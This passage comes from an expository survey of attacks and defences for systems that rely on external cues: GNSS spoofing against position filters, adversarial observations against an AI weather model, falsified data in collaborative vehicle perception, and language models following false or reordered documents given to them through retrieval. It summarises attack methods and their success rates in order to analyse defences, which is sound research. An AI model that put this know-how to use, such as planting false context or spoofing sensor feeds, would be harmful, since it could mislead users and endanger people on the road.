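Suppose the ferry works this way, its prediction has an error of 10 metres each time, and a spoofer adds 5 metres more error to each distance than to the one before. The first false reading is off by 5 metres, scores 0.24 and moves the estimate by 4.8 metres. The second is 10 metres from the truth but only 5.2 metres from the prediction, so it scores 0.26. Every later reading scores about the same, well below the average of 1 for genuine readings. The estimate is wrong by 50 metres by the tenth reading and by 200 metres by the fortieth. The gate would almost certainly have rejected even the 50-metre error if it had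 arrived all at once.

The ferry can check its position against a second estimate that the station never corrects. If a spoofer adds 5 metres of error with each reading, the two estimates would differ by about 50 metres after ten readings. But the uncorrected estimate also drifts as small errors in measured speed and heading add up. If that drift can reach 5 metres per reading, it could account for the whole difference, and the check wouldn't reveal the spoofing.

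The computer can also add up small disagreements over time. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection* (Sabir, Pang and Ashraf, 2026) does this for cars. Its detector compares the movement between successive satellite positions with the movement measured by the car's own sensors. It scores each disagreement much as a gate does, subtracts an allowance for normal disagreement, and adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero. With an allowance of 2, for example, a disagreement that scores 3.8 each time adds 1.8 per reading, so five in a row bring the total to 9, though each would pass a gate set at 6.63. An isolated disagreement soon fades because the normal readings after it pull the total down. A neural network then combines the total with other signs of trouble. The total takes time to build up, and the car may already be following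 the false position during that delay.

### Attacks on self-driving software

Shen and colleagues showed in 2020 that false satellite positions can pass a gate and then cause it to reject accurate readings from other sensors. They studied the positioning software in Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. The software combines satellite positions with readings from motion sensors and a lidar, a laser scanner whose measurements it matches to a stored map. A chi-squared gate screens the readings. The study assumed that the attacker followed the victim in another car, tracked the victim's true position, and controlled the positions that the victim's satellite receiver reported, but could not alter the lidar or the motion sensors.

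Combining the sensors usually limited the effect of false satellite positions. The researchers searched for the most damaging false positions in ten-second stretches of a recorded drive. In 76% of the stretches, these could not shift the position estimate by 0.9 metres, the amount needed to take the car off a local road. In an artificial drive without sensor noise, the largest shift was under 8 centimetres. But in 14% of the recorded stretches, the shift exceeded 2 metres. Large shifts tended to occur when the position estimate was uncertain and the lidar readings had low confidence values, so the software gave more weight to the satellite positions. The estimate then followed the false positions until it was so far from the correct lidar readings that the software rejected the lidar readings.

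Shen and colleagues then simulated an attacker who waited for these moments. If he could keep up the attack for two minutes, he could take the car off the road from at least 97% of starting points on each of six recorded drives, and onto the wrong side from at least 91.3%. Those figures use the attack settings that worked best on each drive; with settings chosen from other drives, the average rates were 84.2% and 80.7%. On one drive the researchers also tried false cues of random size, which took the car off the road only 3.7% of the time and onto the wrong side only 0.2%, so a test with random errors would have made the system look almost safe.

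The evidence comes from recordings and from two simulated scenes in which the car hit a barrier or a traffic sign, not from tests on a real car. For five of the six drives, the researchers had no lidar map and assumed perfect lidar positions, which they argue made the attack harder. The software is several years old, so the success rates don't apply to today's cars.

*Anomaly Detection and Secure Position Estimation* (2025) describes another attack that gets past the chi-squared test and makes a car leave the road. Aldeen and colleagues cite *The Ghost Navigator*, by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, as further evidence that attackers can exploit weaknesses in the software that combines sensor data.

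Detectors have improved too, though each targets only some kinds of false cues. On one set of driving data, Sabir and colleagues' detector had a 99.3% chance of giving a randomly chosen spoofed moment a higher score than a normal one. They assume that the spoofer can't alter the car's motion sensors. In *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026) report that a related detector caught both attacks in another dataset within four readings, but two attacks are too few to establish a detection rate.

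Aldeen and colleagues use a model that interprets images and text to compare the manoeuvre in the satellite track with what the camera and motion sensors show. They recorded real drives in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, and added false tracks afterwards. The model detected every false turn and every case where the track showed movement while the car stood still. It classified 88% to 93% of cases correctly when the reported position froze while the car kept moving. The study did not cover slow drift, because a car that drifts half a lane sideways still appears to be driving straight ahead.

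### False observations that look like noise

A gate limits harm only if a small change in the input produces a small change in the output. This holds for the ferry, where a cue that is wrong by 26 metres moves the estimate by 25 metres, but not always for AI weather models.

*Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) describes an attack on GenCast, a weather forecasting model from Google. GenCast starts from a grid of atmospheric values, which forecasters build by combining observations from satellites and other instruments with an earlier short-range forecast. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew the whole model, which is public, and could slightly alter the grid. To represent control of one satellite among about a hundred, they limited the increase in noise to 0.25% of the standard deviation of the short-range forecast's usual error.

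The researchers tried to create false forecasts of extreme weather at 100 populated places, two days ahead. With the maximum noise allowed, the attack raised the forecast by an average of 31 metres a second for wind, 25°C for temperature, or 221 millimetres for rain over 12 hours. About a third of that noise was enough to produce a forecast of extreme wind or heat. The attack could also hide real disasters. It removed Cyclone Amphan's rain from the forecast for the target region and moved Hurricane Katrina's predicted path away from New Orleans.

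Weather services already check whether observations are consistent in time and space and close to the best estimate, but the attacker's changes were too subtle for these rules. Imgrund and colleagues therefore tried a stronger check, which was given the exact size of the normal noise and flagged any increase. It detected about 3% of the attacks on wind and temperature and 0.2% of those on rain. The attacker had chosen thousands of tiny changes for their joint effect on the model, and a test of their overall size can't measure that effect.

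The researchers altered the finished grid, but someone who controlled a satellite could alter only its raw measurements, which forecasters then combine with other data. A real attacker would also have to keep altering the measurements as new forecasts came out. The experiment is good evidence that the model is sensitive to changes hidden in noise, but weaker evidence that one satellite operator could exploit this today. *Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also found that small changes to the starting conditions could steer an AI forecast towards a chosen result.

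### Comparing several sources

A forecaster could check an extreme AI forecast by running a traditional model, which simulates the physics. Imgrund and colleagues give two reasons why this isn't enough. If an attacker has hidden a storm, the AI model predicts nothing unusual, so nobody runs the check. If the models disagree about a storm, the AI model may still be right, because AI models sometimes predict extreme events earlier and more accurately than traditional ones. Both models would also start from the same altered observations, so the check depends on the traditional model being less sensitive to them.

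Walter and colleagues compared sources that differ more. Their system, designed for people supervising a crewless vessel from shore, combines AIS messages with the vessel's radar and camera. It checks whether a ship in one source also appears in the others, whether the positions match, and whether the size given over AIS fits the radar echo. The size check is meant to catch an attacker who broadcasts a tanker's identity from the position of a buoy, since the buoy's radar echo is too small for a tanker. Each check that a contact passes raises the system's confidence in it by a fixed amount, and each failure lowers that confidence.

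The researchers used data from an uncrewed vessel off Plymouth, England, and measured the squared error in the system's confidence. A perfect system would be fully confident in every real ship and have no confidence in any false one.

| Scenes | Error without comparison | Error with comparison | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic | 0.17 | 0.12 | 29% |
| One false AIS or radar contact | 0.51 | 0.00 | 100% |
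| Three false contacts | 0.64 | 0.51 | 20% |
| Five false contacts | 0.62 | 0.44 | 29% |

The paper's summary reports a reduction of up to 100% for spoofing, but that figure holds only for a single false contact. A likely reason the reduction is smaller with several is that false AIS and radar contacts may match each other, while a lone one has nothing to match it. Attacks on images showed a similar difference. The comparison removed all of the error when the researchers altered only the camera picture, but only 35% when they altered the radar and AIS images together, where compressing the images worked better.

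Comparing sources helps most when an attacker can't falsify two of them at once. But it can also make the system less confident in a real vessel that the supervisor needs to see, such as a small wooden boat that has no AIS and may return only a faint radar echo.

### Where a cue is hardest to check

A vessel can check an AIS message against its radar only if the radar covers the reported position. But AIS is most useful where something such as a headland blocks the radar. This problem is common because a cue is most useful where local sensing is poor, which also makes the cue harder to check.

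The next table uses the ferry's gate to show how large the problem is. It varies only the accuracy of the ferry's own sensor, keeping the station's error at 2 metres and the limit at 6.63.

| Error of the ferry's sensor | Error after an honest station reading | Largest falsehood that passes | Shift it causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.9 m | 6 m | 1 m |
| 3 m | 1.7 m | 9 m | 6 m |
| 10 m | 2.0 m | 26 m | 25 m |
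| 100 m | 2.0 m | 258 m | 258 m |

A ferry with the best sensor hardly needs the station's readings, and false ones can hardly affect it. With the worst sensor, an accurate reading cuts the error fiftyfold, but a false one can put the ferry a quarter of a kilometre out. With no sensor, the ferry has no gate. A temporary loss of signal has a similar effect, because the ferry's prediction error grows during the outage and the gate widens with it. The ferry therefore most needs the first reading after an outage, which is also the easiest to fake.

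Shen and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Baidu's software was accurate to about 5 centimetres in normal use and resisted nearly all random false cues. With two general-purpose programs that had errors of more than a metre, random false cues sent the car off the road in over 95% of attempts.

The conflict between a cue's value and the ease of testing it is much weaker when the cue saves searching. A lookout camera may need two minutes to find a fire by itself but only seconds to check a reported one, so a satellite's hotspot report can be both valuable and easy to test. The conflict is strongest when the cue supplies a number or an answer that the system can't get any other way.

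### Using a cue that the system can't yet check

Designers can check a cue against a source that measures something different but would still reveal an error. For example, a car's camera can show that the car is leaving its lane, even though it can't show where on Earth the car is. Shen and colleagues suggested using lane detection to check the combined position, and noted that Baidu's software at the time used it only to calibrate cameras. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, a later paper by Shen, Luo and colleagues, presents a defence that uses lane detection to correct the deviation as well as detect it. Correction matters because a car that only rejects its position may have to stop in the middle of a motorway. Lane detection has its own weaknesses, including worn markings, deliberate lane changes and attacks on the camera.

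A system can also act on a cue and check it later, as long as it can still reverse the action. Suppose that in fog the ferry's own sensor detects the dock only from 60 metres away. The ferry can approach using the distance the station reports and check that distance once the sensor detects the dock, but only if it can still stop in time. If it slows by 0.1 metres a second every second, stopping from its normal speed takes nearly 350 metres. To stop within 60 metres, it must approach at no more than about 3.5 metres a second.

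Under this speed limit, the station can tell the ferry to continue but can't make it go faster than is safe with its own sensor alone. Keeping to the limit for the last kilometre adds just under three minutes to the trip. The ferry has to estimate where that kilometre begins without relying on the station, because a false distance from the station could delay the slowdown. It could use its speed and the time since departure, for example, and must slow down early enough to allow for error in the estimate.

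Restrictions on action don't help when a false cue leads a system to do nothing. If a weather service requires two independent sources before it orders an evacuation, an attacker will find it harder to cause one by faking a hurricane, but can prevent a necessary one by hiding a real hurricane from just one source. The service could put rescue teams on standby when a single source reports a storm, and require independent confirmation both to order an evacuation and to cancel a warning.

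## Filtering false reports between vehicles that share sensor data

*Collaborative perception* combines sensor data from several vehicles, and sometimes from roadside units, into one picture of the traffic. When a car receives a report of a cyclist hidden around a blind corner, beyond the view of its own camera, it may be able to check the report against data from a third vehicle with a view of the same spot. But each added vehicle is also another source that an attacker may control, and its false reports would still carry a valid signature.

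### What vehicles can share

Vehicles can share data at three stages of processing. They can send raw measurements, usually the cloud of points that a lidar records. They can send *features*, the grid of numbers that a neural network calculates from those points before it identifies objects. Or they can send a list of detected objects, with the position, size and heading of each. The receiving car merges this data with its own and uses the result to plan its driving.

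The data rates below are illustrative and assume ten updates a second, a lidar that records 100,000 points per sweep at 16 bytes each, and a list of 50 objects at 40 bytes each. The feature grid has 64 two-byte numbers at each of 140,000 locations, the number of locations that *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) gives for a typical model.

| Data shared | Data rate per vehicle | Accuracy | What a compromised vehicle can do |
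|---|---|---|---|
| Raw measurements | 128 Mbit/s | Usually the highest | Invent or delete lidar points, which must look physically plausible |
| Features | 1,400 Mbit/s, or 14 after hundredfold compression | In between | Alter numbers that people can't read, so that the merged result changes |
| Object list | 0.16 Mbit/s | Usually the lowest | Add, delete or move an entry |

Features save capacity only if the sender compresses them or leaves out the empty parts of the grid. Most recent research uses them anyway, and Hu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *CP-uniGuard*, consider them the best balance between accuracy and communication load.

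Sharing sensor data can make vehicles' perception much more accurate. In *All Vehicles Can Lie*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested object detection on V2X-Sim, a simulated dataset. They used average precision, a score out of 100 that rises as the system finds more real objects and reports fewer false ones. One vehicle alone scored 56.4, and five vehicles sharing features scored 80.7. Hu and colleagues used the same dataset for a different task, labelling every patch of ground as seen from above, and the overall score rose only from 37.1 to 40.5. The score for labelling vehicles rose most, from 47.1 to 55.6, while the score for pedestrians barely changed and the score for buildings fell slightly. Both studies tested only feature sharing, so their results don't show how performance would change with raw data or object lists.

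Falsifying features takes more skill than editing an object list, because the attacker has to predict how the receiver's network will respond. But vehicles that share features often run the same model, so an attacker can study the copy in his own car.

### From ghost cars to hard braking

*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2024), a study led by Qingzhao Zhang, showed that one compromised vehicle could make a ghost car appear in another car's view or make a real one vanish. It also proposed a defence called CAD, in which vehicles exchange maps of the areas they see as free or occupied. CAD raises an alarm if the merged picture puts a car where some vehicle sees empty road. In *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (2026), Tao, Hu and colleagues ran the ghost attack on simulated traffic. It succeeded 92% of the time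 with no defence, and CAD stopped 84% of the ghosts.

A false car that appears for only one frame, a tenth of a second, may have no effect on how a vehicle drives. Zhang and colleagues therefore examined how false data affects driving in their 2026 study. They assumed an attacker who controlled one participating vehicle and knew the shared detection model, but could not alter other vehicles' messages and did not know the victim's software for tracking, prediction and planning. The attacker shifted the apparent position of a real car close to the victim, by at most half a metre in each frame, rather than inventing a car. Driving software tracks each car over several frames to predict where it will go, so a small sideways shift can look like the start of a lane change.

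| What the test measured | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Car appears close to the false position | Simulated traffic, 300 cases | 75–94% |
| Car appears close to the false position | Recordings from real vehicles, 200 cases | 76% |
| Software predicts a gap under 3 m | Simulated traffic, 102 scenes | 19–50% |
| Software predicts a gap under 3 m | Recordings from real vehicles, 45 scenes | 7–11% |
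| Car brakes for no reason | Driving simulator, 12 runs | 9 runs |
| Car brakes dangerously late | Driving simulator, 10 runs | 4 runs |

The first two rows show detection errors, from shifts of 0.5 to 2 metres in a single frame. The next two show prediction errors. A predicted gap under 3 metres would make typical driving software brake hard, but it does not mean the cars would collide. The paper's summary reports that the attack triggers unsafe behaviour in up to 50% of scenarios, but that figure comes from simulated traffic. On real recordings the highest rate was 11%, perhaps partly because the cars were further apart to begin with.

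Only the simulator runs show what a car would do. The false lane changes cut the victim's speed by an average of 11.7 km/h, about half, within a second. In the late-braking runs, a stopped car partly blocked the lane, and the attacker made it seem to be outside the lane. The time left before a collision fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5, and at least one run ended in a crash. However, the attacker was the only vehicle sharing data with the victim in these runs, so no honest vehicle could contradict the false reports.

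Nobody drove a real car in this study, which is normal for the field. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed about 400 publications and found that most testing uses simulation, curated datasets and offline replays. There is therefore good evidence that small false shifts can get through and affect braking, but only weak evidence of how often this would happen on a road.

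CAD missed most of these shifts, detecting between 5% and 13% of the attacks in the simulated scenes. It raises an alarm when the disputed area exceeds about 2.7 square metres. A ghost car covers about seven square metres of empty road, but a four-metre-long car shifted half a metre sideways covers only two square metres that it didn't cover before.

Zhang and colleagues propose a closer check, PoseGuard. For each object that could affect the car's path, it compares the position given by the car's own sensors with the position in the merged data. If the two disagree, it compares only the features that each vehicle sent for that object, because a change this small disappears in an average over the whole grid. With a 5% false-alarm rate, PoseGuard detected 58–84% of the attacks in simulated scenes and about half of those in real recordings.

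PoseGuard works mainly because attackers exaggerate the features they share to outweigh those from honest vehicles. Without the exaggeration, the attack on single frames still succeeded in 42–68% of the simulated cases, and PoseGuard detected only 9–15% of the attempts. An attacker who knew about the defence could leave out the exaggeration and accept more failures.

### Drawing a clean subset

ROBOSAC, a defence from 2023, tests partners in small groups. The car first detects objects using only its own sensors. It then picks a few partners at random, merges their data with its own and compares the result with its original detections. If the two agree well enough, it uses that group's data. Otherwise, it picks another group at random.

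Suppose a car has five partners, two of them hostile, and repeatedly picks two at random. The first is honest with probability 3/5 and the second with probability 2/4, so both are honest 30% of the time. The chance that 13 picks all include a hostile partner is 0.7¹³, or about 1%, so 13 picks give about a 99% chance of at least one honest pair.

| Partners per draw | Chance that a draw is clean | Draws for a 99% chance of a clean one |
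|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 6 |
| 2 | 30% | 13 |
| 3 | 10% | 44 |

Larger groups offer more viewpoints but are more likely to include a hostile partner. The table assumes that the car may draw the same group twice. With five partners, if seven of the ten possible pairs include a hostile partner, a car that never repeats a pair will find one without a hostile partner by the eighth draw.

Designers choose the group size and the number of draws based on how many partners they expect to be hostile, but Hu and colleagues point out that the actual number is usually unknown. If designers expect one hostile partner and draw three partners at a time, ten draws give a 99% chance of a group with no hostile partners, but the chance falls to 65% if there are actually two.

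Each draw also takes time, because the car has to merge the data and detect the objects again. If that takes 20 milliseconds, 13 draws take 260 milliseconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels 3.6 metres in that time. In Yu and colleagues' tests with five vehicles, ROBOSAC averaged 7.1 checks per frame and once needed 46.

Finding a clean group helps only if the comparison can identify it as clean. Half-metre shifts barely change the result, and ROBOSAC detected at most 5% of them in Zhang and colleagues' single-frame tests. The comparison can also lead the car to reject an honest group for reporting objects the car can't see, even though it needs partners to detect those objects.

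### Splitting the group in half

CP-Guard and its extended version, CP-uniGuard, check a car's partners in groups and don't need an estimate of how many are hostile. The car splits its partners in half, merges each half's data with its own, and compares each result with what it detects from its own data alone. If the two match closely enough, it accepts that half. Otherwise it splits the half again, and continues until it has isolated the hostile partners or found enough honest ones. With 16 partners and one hostile, this takes eight checks, compared with 16 for testing each partner separately.

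With few vehicles, CP-Guard's splitting method can take more checks than testing each vehicle once. Yu and colleagues tested it with five vehicles, and it averaged 6.7 checks per frame. Hu and colleagues prove a worst-case limit of 2*m*⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + *n* − *m* checks for *n* vehicles, of which *m* are hostile. This doesn't guarantee fewer checks either, because the limit is more than *n* whenever any vehicle is hostile.

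Honest vehicles' views agree more closely in some scenes than in others, so CP-uniGuard adjusts its threshold as it runs. It keeps the recent agreement scores of the groups it accepted and of those it rejected, and moves the threshold towards a point between the two sets. This should help when a car enters a crowded junction. But the system sorts the scores by its own decisions, so it then counts any false report it accepts as honest. An attacker who starts with small falsehoods might be able to move the threshold gradually. The proof that the threshold is reliable assumes that the distribution of scores in each set stays the same, but this attack would change it.

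CP-uniGuard works well against attacks that disturb the whole picture. In the ground-labelling task, the strongest attack cut the score from 40.5 with honest partners to 14.3, below the 37.1 that the car achieved alone. CP-uniGuard restored it to 39.3.

### Using earlier frames

ROBOSAC and CP-Guard both use the car's own view as the reference. Yu and colleagues argue that this view may also be false, for example if someone fires a laser at the car's lidar. Their Bayesian method does not assume that any vehicle is trustworthy, and uses the last accepted frame as the reference. The overlap between objects in successive frames normally scores about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it rarely exceeded 0.3 under the attacks the researchers tried.

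If the similarity falls below 0.35, the method splits all the vehicles, including the car itself, into two groups and compares each group's result with the reference. It records how often each vehicle has been in a group that passed. The share of passes also indicates how many vehicles are hostile, because a random half of the vehicles leaves out one hostile vehicle about half of the time, two about a quarter and three about an eighth. If a quarter of the tests pass, there are probably two hostile vehicles. The method then calculates the probability that each vehicle is honest and groups the most suspicious ones together in the next frame. Once the estimated number of hostile vehicles settles, the method excludes that many vehicles, starting with the least trustworthy.

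With two of five vehicles hostile, one standard attack lowered average precision from 80.7 to 17.0, and the defence raised it to 68.9. A vehicle working alone scored 56.4. Across three kinds of attack, the defence recovered 79–87% of the lost accuracy. The paper's summary describes these figures as percentages of the accuracy before the attack, but its results table doesn't support that. The defence needed an average of 2.5 checks per frame and usually identified the hostile vehicles within five frames. Identifying them took about 100 frames in groups of 15 vehicles and up to 500 in groups of 20. At ten frames a second, 500 frames last 50 seconds, and the vehicles may have separated by then.

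The method assumes that the first frame is correct. It also ignores attacks that change little between frames. In the braking experiments, small shifts such as moving one car by half a metre were enough to make the simulated car brake, but they leave the list of objects almost the same, so the Bayesian checks would probably never start. This contradicts Yu and colleagues' view that such attacks are tolerable because they have little effect on what the car perceives.

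Using earlier frames can also make a weak test more reliable. Suppose a check detects 80% of false frames but also flags 5% of genuine ones. At ten frames a second, it raises a false alarm every two seconds on average, too often for controlling the brakes. If the car acts only when three of the last five frames fail the check, it detects 94% of sustained attacks, and the false-alarm rate falls to about 0.1%. These figures assume that errors in successive frames are independent, which they seldom are. Detection also takes up to half a second, and the attacks on recorded and simulated scenes lasted only three frames.

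### An attacker who looks for blind spots

Tao and colleagues designed an attack that adapts to what the honest vehicles can see. The attacker controls one genuine participant, knows the shared model and receives the features that the other vehicles send. If the vehicles use CAD as a defence, he also receives their maps of free and occupied ground, which help him evade it. He uses this information to work out which places no honest vehicle can see, and puts the ghost there.

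The table gives the share of ghosts that each defence stopped. GCP checks whether objects move plausibly over several frames. For the lasting ghosts, the researchers used a version of ROBOSAC that also compares successive frames.

| Defence | Earlier attack, brief ghost | Adaptive attack, brief ghost | Earlier attack, lasting ghost | Adaptive attack, lasting ghost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROBOSAC | 12% | 15% | 38% | 37% |
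| CP-Guard | 18% | 17% | 24% | 26% |
| GCP | 12% | 13% | 42% | 42% |
| CAD | 84% | 32% | 100% | 63% |

The paper's headline result, a cut of up to 62% in defence success, applies only to CAD against brief ghosts, where the success rate fell from 83.5% to 32.0%. The other defences already missed most ghosts, and adapting the attack made little difference. Hiding real cars from CAD was harder than adding ghosts because the attacker can't choose where real cars are, and CAD's success rate fell only from 90% to 78%.

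Ghosts that last longer are easier to detect and more likely to affect driving. With three-frame persistence, CAD stopped 63% of the adaptive ghosts, so the figure of 32% overstates the danger to a car that waits for several frames before braking. Zhang and colleagues also argue that ghosts in blind spots rarely matter, because the places a car can't see are mostly far away. But Tao and colleagues kept their ghosts within a zone 20 metres square, reasoning that objects that close can affect driving decisions. They did not run any driving software, so it is unclear how often a well-hidden ghost would make a car brake.

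They suggest several countermeasures, including adding noise to the shared maps, sharing views at random or in encrypted form, and looking for objects that appear suddenly and persist. They did not test these measures, which they warn can make collaborative perception less accurate. One of their experiments suggests that hiding the maps would help. When the attacker had to estimate the maps and got 30% wrong, CAD stopped 52% of brief ghosts instead of 32%. However, noise in the maps would also make CAD's own comparisons less reliable.

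### Honest faults that look like attacks

A partner vehicle can report false positions by mistake. It reports objects relative to itself, so an error in its own position shifts everything it reports. An error of one degree in its heading moves an object 50 metres away by almost 90 centimetres. Combined with a position error of 50 centimetres, the typical error is about a metre, twice the shift that the attacker needed. A threshold strict enough to detect the attack would therefore also reject many honest partners.

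CAD detected 47–73% of the single-frame shifts in simulated traffic but only 21.5% in recordings from real vehicles, because the real vehicles' maps often disagreed even without an attack.

The pattern of errors can help distinguish a fault from an attack. If a partner vehicle misjudges its own position, every object it reports shifts in the same direction, and if it misjudges its heading, distant objects shift more than near ones. The receiving car can estimate such an error from objects that both vehicles see and then subtract it. If a partner places nine cars correctly and a tenth half a metre out of its lane, a position fault is unlikely to be the cause.

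Delay also makes objects appear in the wrong place. Tao and colleagues put normal radio delays between vehicles at 20 to 100 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres in 100 milliseconds, so merging its old position with a current one can make it appear as two overlapping cars. The receiver can use a time stamp and the car's speed to estimate where the car is now. If the car begins braking hard at 6 metres per second squared just after its position is measured, the estimate is off by 3 centimetres after 100 milliseconds and by 3 metres after a second. Designers can use this calculation to set a maximum age for reports.

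Lost messages can make real objects disappear from a car's merged picture. Suppose the picture contains ten objects, seven of which only one partner can see. If that partner's message doesn't arrive, three objects remain, and the similarity between the frames before and after the loss falls to 0.3. This is below the Bayesian method's threshold, so the lost message would trigger a search for hostile vehicles. The receiver should record that the message is missing and keep the seven objects for a short time, with growing uncertainty about their positions.

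### What to share, with whom, and what it may trigger

An object list is a sensible starting point where radio capacity is limited or the vehicles run different software. It is the easiest form of shared data to falsify, but also the easiest to inspect, because the receiver can test each entry and trace it to its sender. If two vehicles disagree about an object, the receiver could ask for the raw measurements around it. A thousand lidar points take up 16 kilobytes, 1% of a full sweep. Features make more sense when the extra accuracy matters and the system has the resources to check individual objects. In either case, the receiver should check each partner's data before merging it, because one partner's contribution is hard to remove afterwards.

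A vehicle has fewer blind spots when it shares data with more partners. Against the adaptive attack, CAD stopped 15% of brief ghosts with one honest vehicle in the network, 32% with two and 36% with three. But the third honest vehicle helped much less than the second, and each added partner increases radio traffic, the number of checks and the risk of including a hostile one. If 1% of vehicles are compromised, independently of each other, the chance that at least one of five partners is compromised is 5%, and with 20 partners it is 18%. A few partners with different views of the road ahead are therefore more useful than many with the same view.

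The most important choice is how the car may respond to an unconfirmed report. A report of a cyclist behind a corner could allow gentle braking from 50 to 30 km/h, which takes about 40 metres at 1.5 metres per second squared. If the cyclist appears, the car can then stop in 6 metres of hard braking instead of 16. A false report would delay the car by a second or two. Emergency braking should need confirmation from the car's own sensors or from other vehicles with independent views, because a sudden stop on a clear road can cause a rear-end collision.

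A partner's report alone should not make the car less cautious. It may add an object, but it should not delete one that the car's own sensors detect or move it out of the car's path. In the late-braking runs, this rule would have kept the stopped car in the lane if the victim's own lidar had placed it there. However, the rule also prevents partners from correcting the car's false detections, so the car will sometimes brake for a shadow or a plastic bag. A stricter rule would ignore partners wherever the car's own sensors are good enough, but Zhang and colleagues consider it an open problem to do this reliably without missing hidden objects.

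## Deciding when a language model should follow a document it is given

Unlike a car, which can check a partner's report against its own lidar, a language model can check a document only against what it learned in training. An airline's chatbot can't have learned in training about a refund policy that changed this morning, so it has to rely on a document for that. But it did learn how many days are in a week, and it should not change its answer because a web page gives a different number.

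A language model draws on its trained knowledge and its *context*, the text it is given when it answers, such as a web page or a customer's file. When the two conflict, the designer has to decide which the model should follow.

### How a document reaches the model

Most systems supply documents through *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). The system turns the user's question into a search query and searches a collection of documents, by matching words or by comparing *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent meaning. It selects the few best matches, sometimes after a second model has re-ordered them, and puts the selected text into the prompt with the question. The language model then writes an answer.

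Do, Taleka and colleagues (*IRB*, 2026) wrote software that generated 1,000 questions from recent Wikipedia articles, and gave eight models the top five documents for each. On questions with English sources, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 42% without documents to 85% with them, and Llama 4 Scout's rose from 9% to 76%. Search quality varied more than the models did. On a scale of 0 to 100 for ranking the right documents highly, word matching scored 76 when those documents were in English and 13 when they were in another language, while embeddings scored 69 and 50 respectively.

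When the search missed a document that the question needed, GPT-5 answered 55% of questions correctly, down from 83%. According to Do and colleagues, models mostly declined to answer in these cases rather than making more mistakes. This fits GPT-5, whose wrong answers rose only from 16% to 18%, but Llama 4 Scout's rose from 26% to 37%. Supplying more documents made both right and wrong answers more common in the two models they tested, because the models declined less often.

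### Why studies disagree about which source wins

Early researchers worried that models ignored their documents. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) replaced the answer in a passage with another name, so that in one passage the United States declared war on Taiwan rather than Germany in 1917. They counted only questions that a model had answered correctly from the original passage. Models trained on a general set of questions still gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and models trained on news questions up to 75%.

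Studies seem to disagree about how often models follow a document they are given. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes to Longpre and colleagues the finding that models ignored documents about 47% of the time on average, and contrasts it with a 2024 study by Xie and colleagues in which models followed fluent false passages about 96% of the time. The paper argues that such studies tested different situations. When the prompt contains only a document and a question, the document's quality matters most. When the model has already given its own answer, the outcome depends on how well it knows the fact. When the task names the source to use, that instruction determines which source the model follows. A large number of agreeing passages can also override what the model learned.

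To test this, Jeripity Venkata gave five models 450 questions, mostly about films and books, each with one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director. The last column comes from a smaller test of 100 questions, in which the prompt warned that the document might contain errors.

| Model | Followed the false sentence when it came alone | After the model had given its own answer | When told to use its own knowledge |
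|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |

When the prompt told the models to use only the document, all five followed the false sentence essentially every time. The instruction therefore changed GPT-5.5's behaviour by 94 percentage points. Familiarity with the fact had a smaller effect. After giving its own answer, GPT-5.5 switched to the false one for 95% of obscure subjects and 71% of popular ones. (The paper's discussion of safety gives 95% for well-known facts, but its results table shows that this figure belongs to the obscure ones.)

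These percentages include questions that the models couldn't answer correctly alone, so they are not misled rates. Without a document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of questions correctly, and a model with no good answer of its own has little basis for rejecting the one in the prompt.

The experiments support the claims about instructions and earlier answers, but they don't explain the 47%. Jeripity Venkata attributes that figure to clumsy editing, since a swapped name can clash with the rest of the passage in a way that fluent false text does not. The new tests used single sentences, which have no surrounding text to clash with, and never compared clumsy passages with fluent ones. Some of the sentences were absurd, including one that made an Assyrian king the father of the American politician Rand Paul, yet most models followed nearly all of them. Changes in the models could explain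 the gap just as well. The 2021 models were much smaller, and the researchers had trained them to answer questions like the ones in the test. The 47% is also an average, and the choice of training questions made the difference between 20% and 75%. The figure applies to those older models and should not guide the design of a current system.

Older work also supports the claim about the amount of evidence. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), models still gave 2% to 15% of their memorised answers after the researchers altered every passage. When the researchers altered only some passages, the models tended to give the original answer.

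### Conflicting documents about health

Real documents are longer and less tidy than test sentences. The health study by Zhang and colleagues paired real web pages that took opposite sides. It shows how much the value of a document depends on the model reading it. The table gives the accuracy of five of the eight models in the study, with break-even reliability calculated from the first three columns.

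| Model | No document | Correct document | Wrong document | Both, correct first | Both, wrong first | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 97.5% | 64.5% | 94.5% | 81.1% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.2% | 95.5% | 42.3% | 83.3% | 78.8% | 71% |
| Meditron3-8B (medical) | 82.4% | 91.1% | 60.8% | 79.6% | 79.8% | 71% |
| Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B (medical) | 83.8% | 87.6% | 41.5% | 70.2% | 63.2% | 92% |
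| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% | 59.6% | 54.4% | None |

A search engine that returned a correct page 80% of the time would help the first three models and harm the other two. The order of the pages matters too. GPT-4o lost 13 points when the wrong page came first, so whoever controls the ranking can influence the answer without writing anything false.

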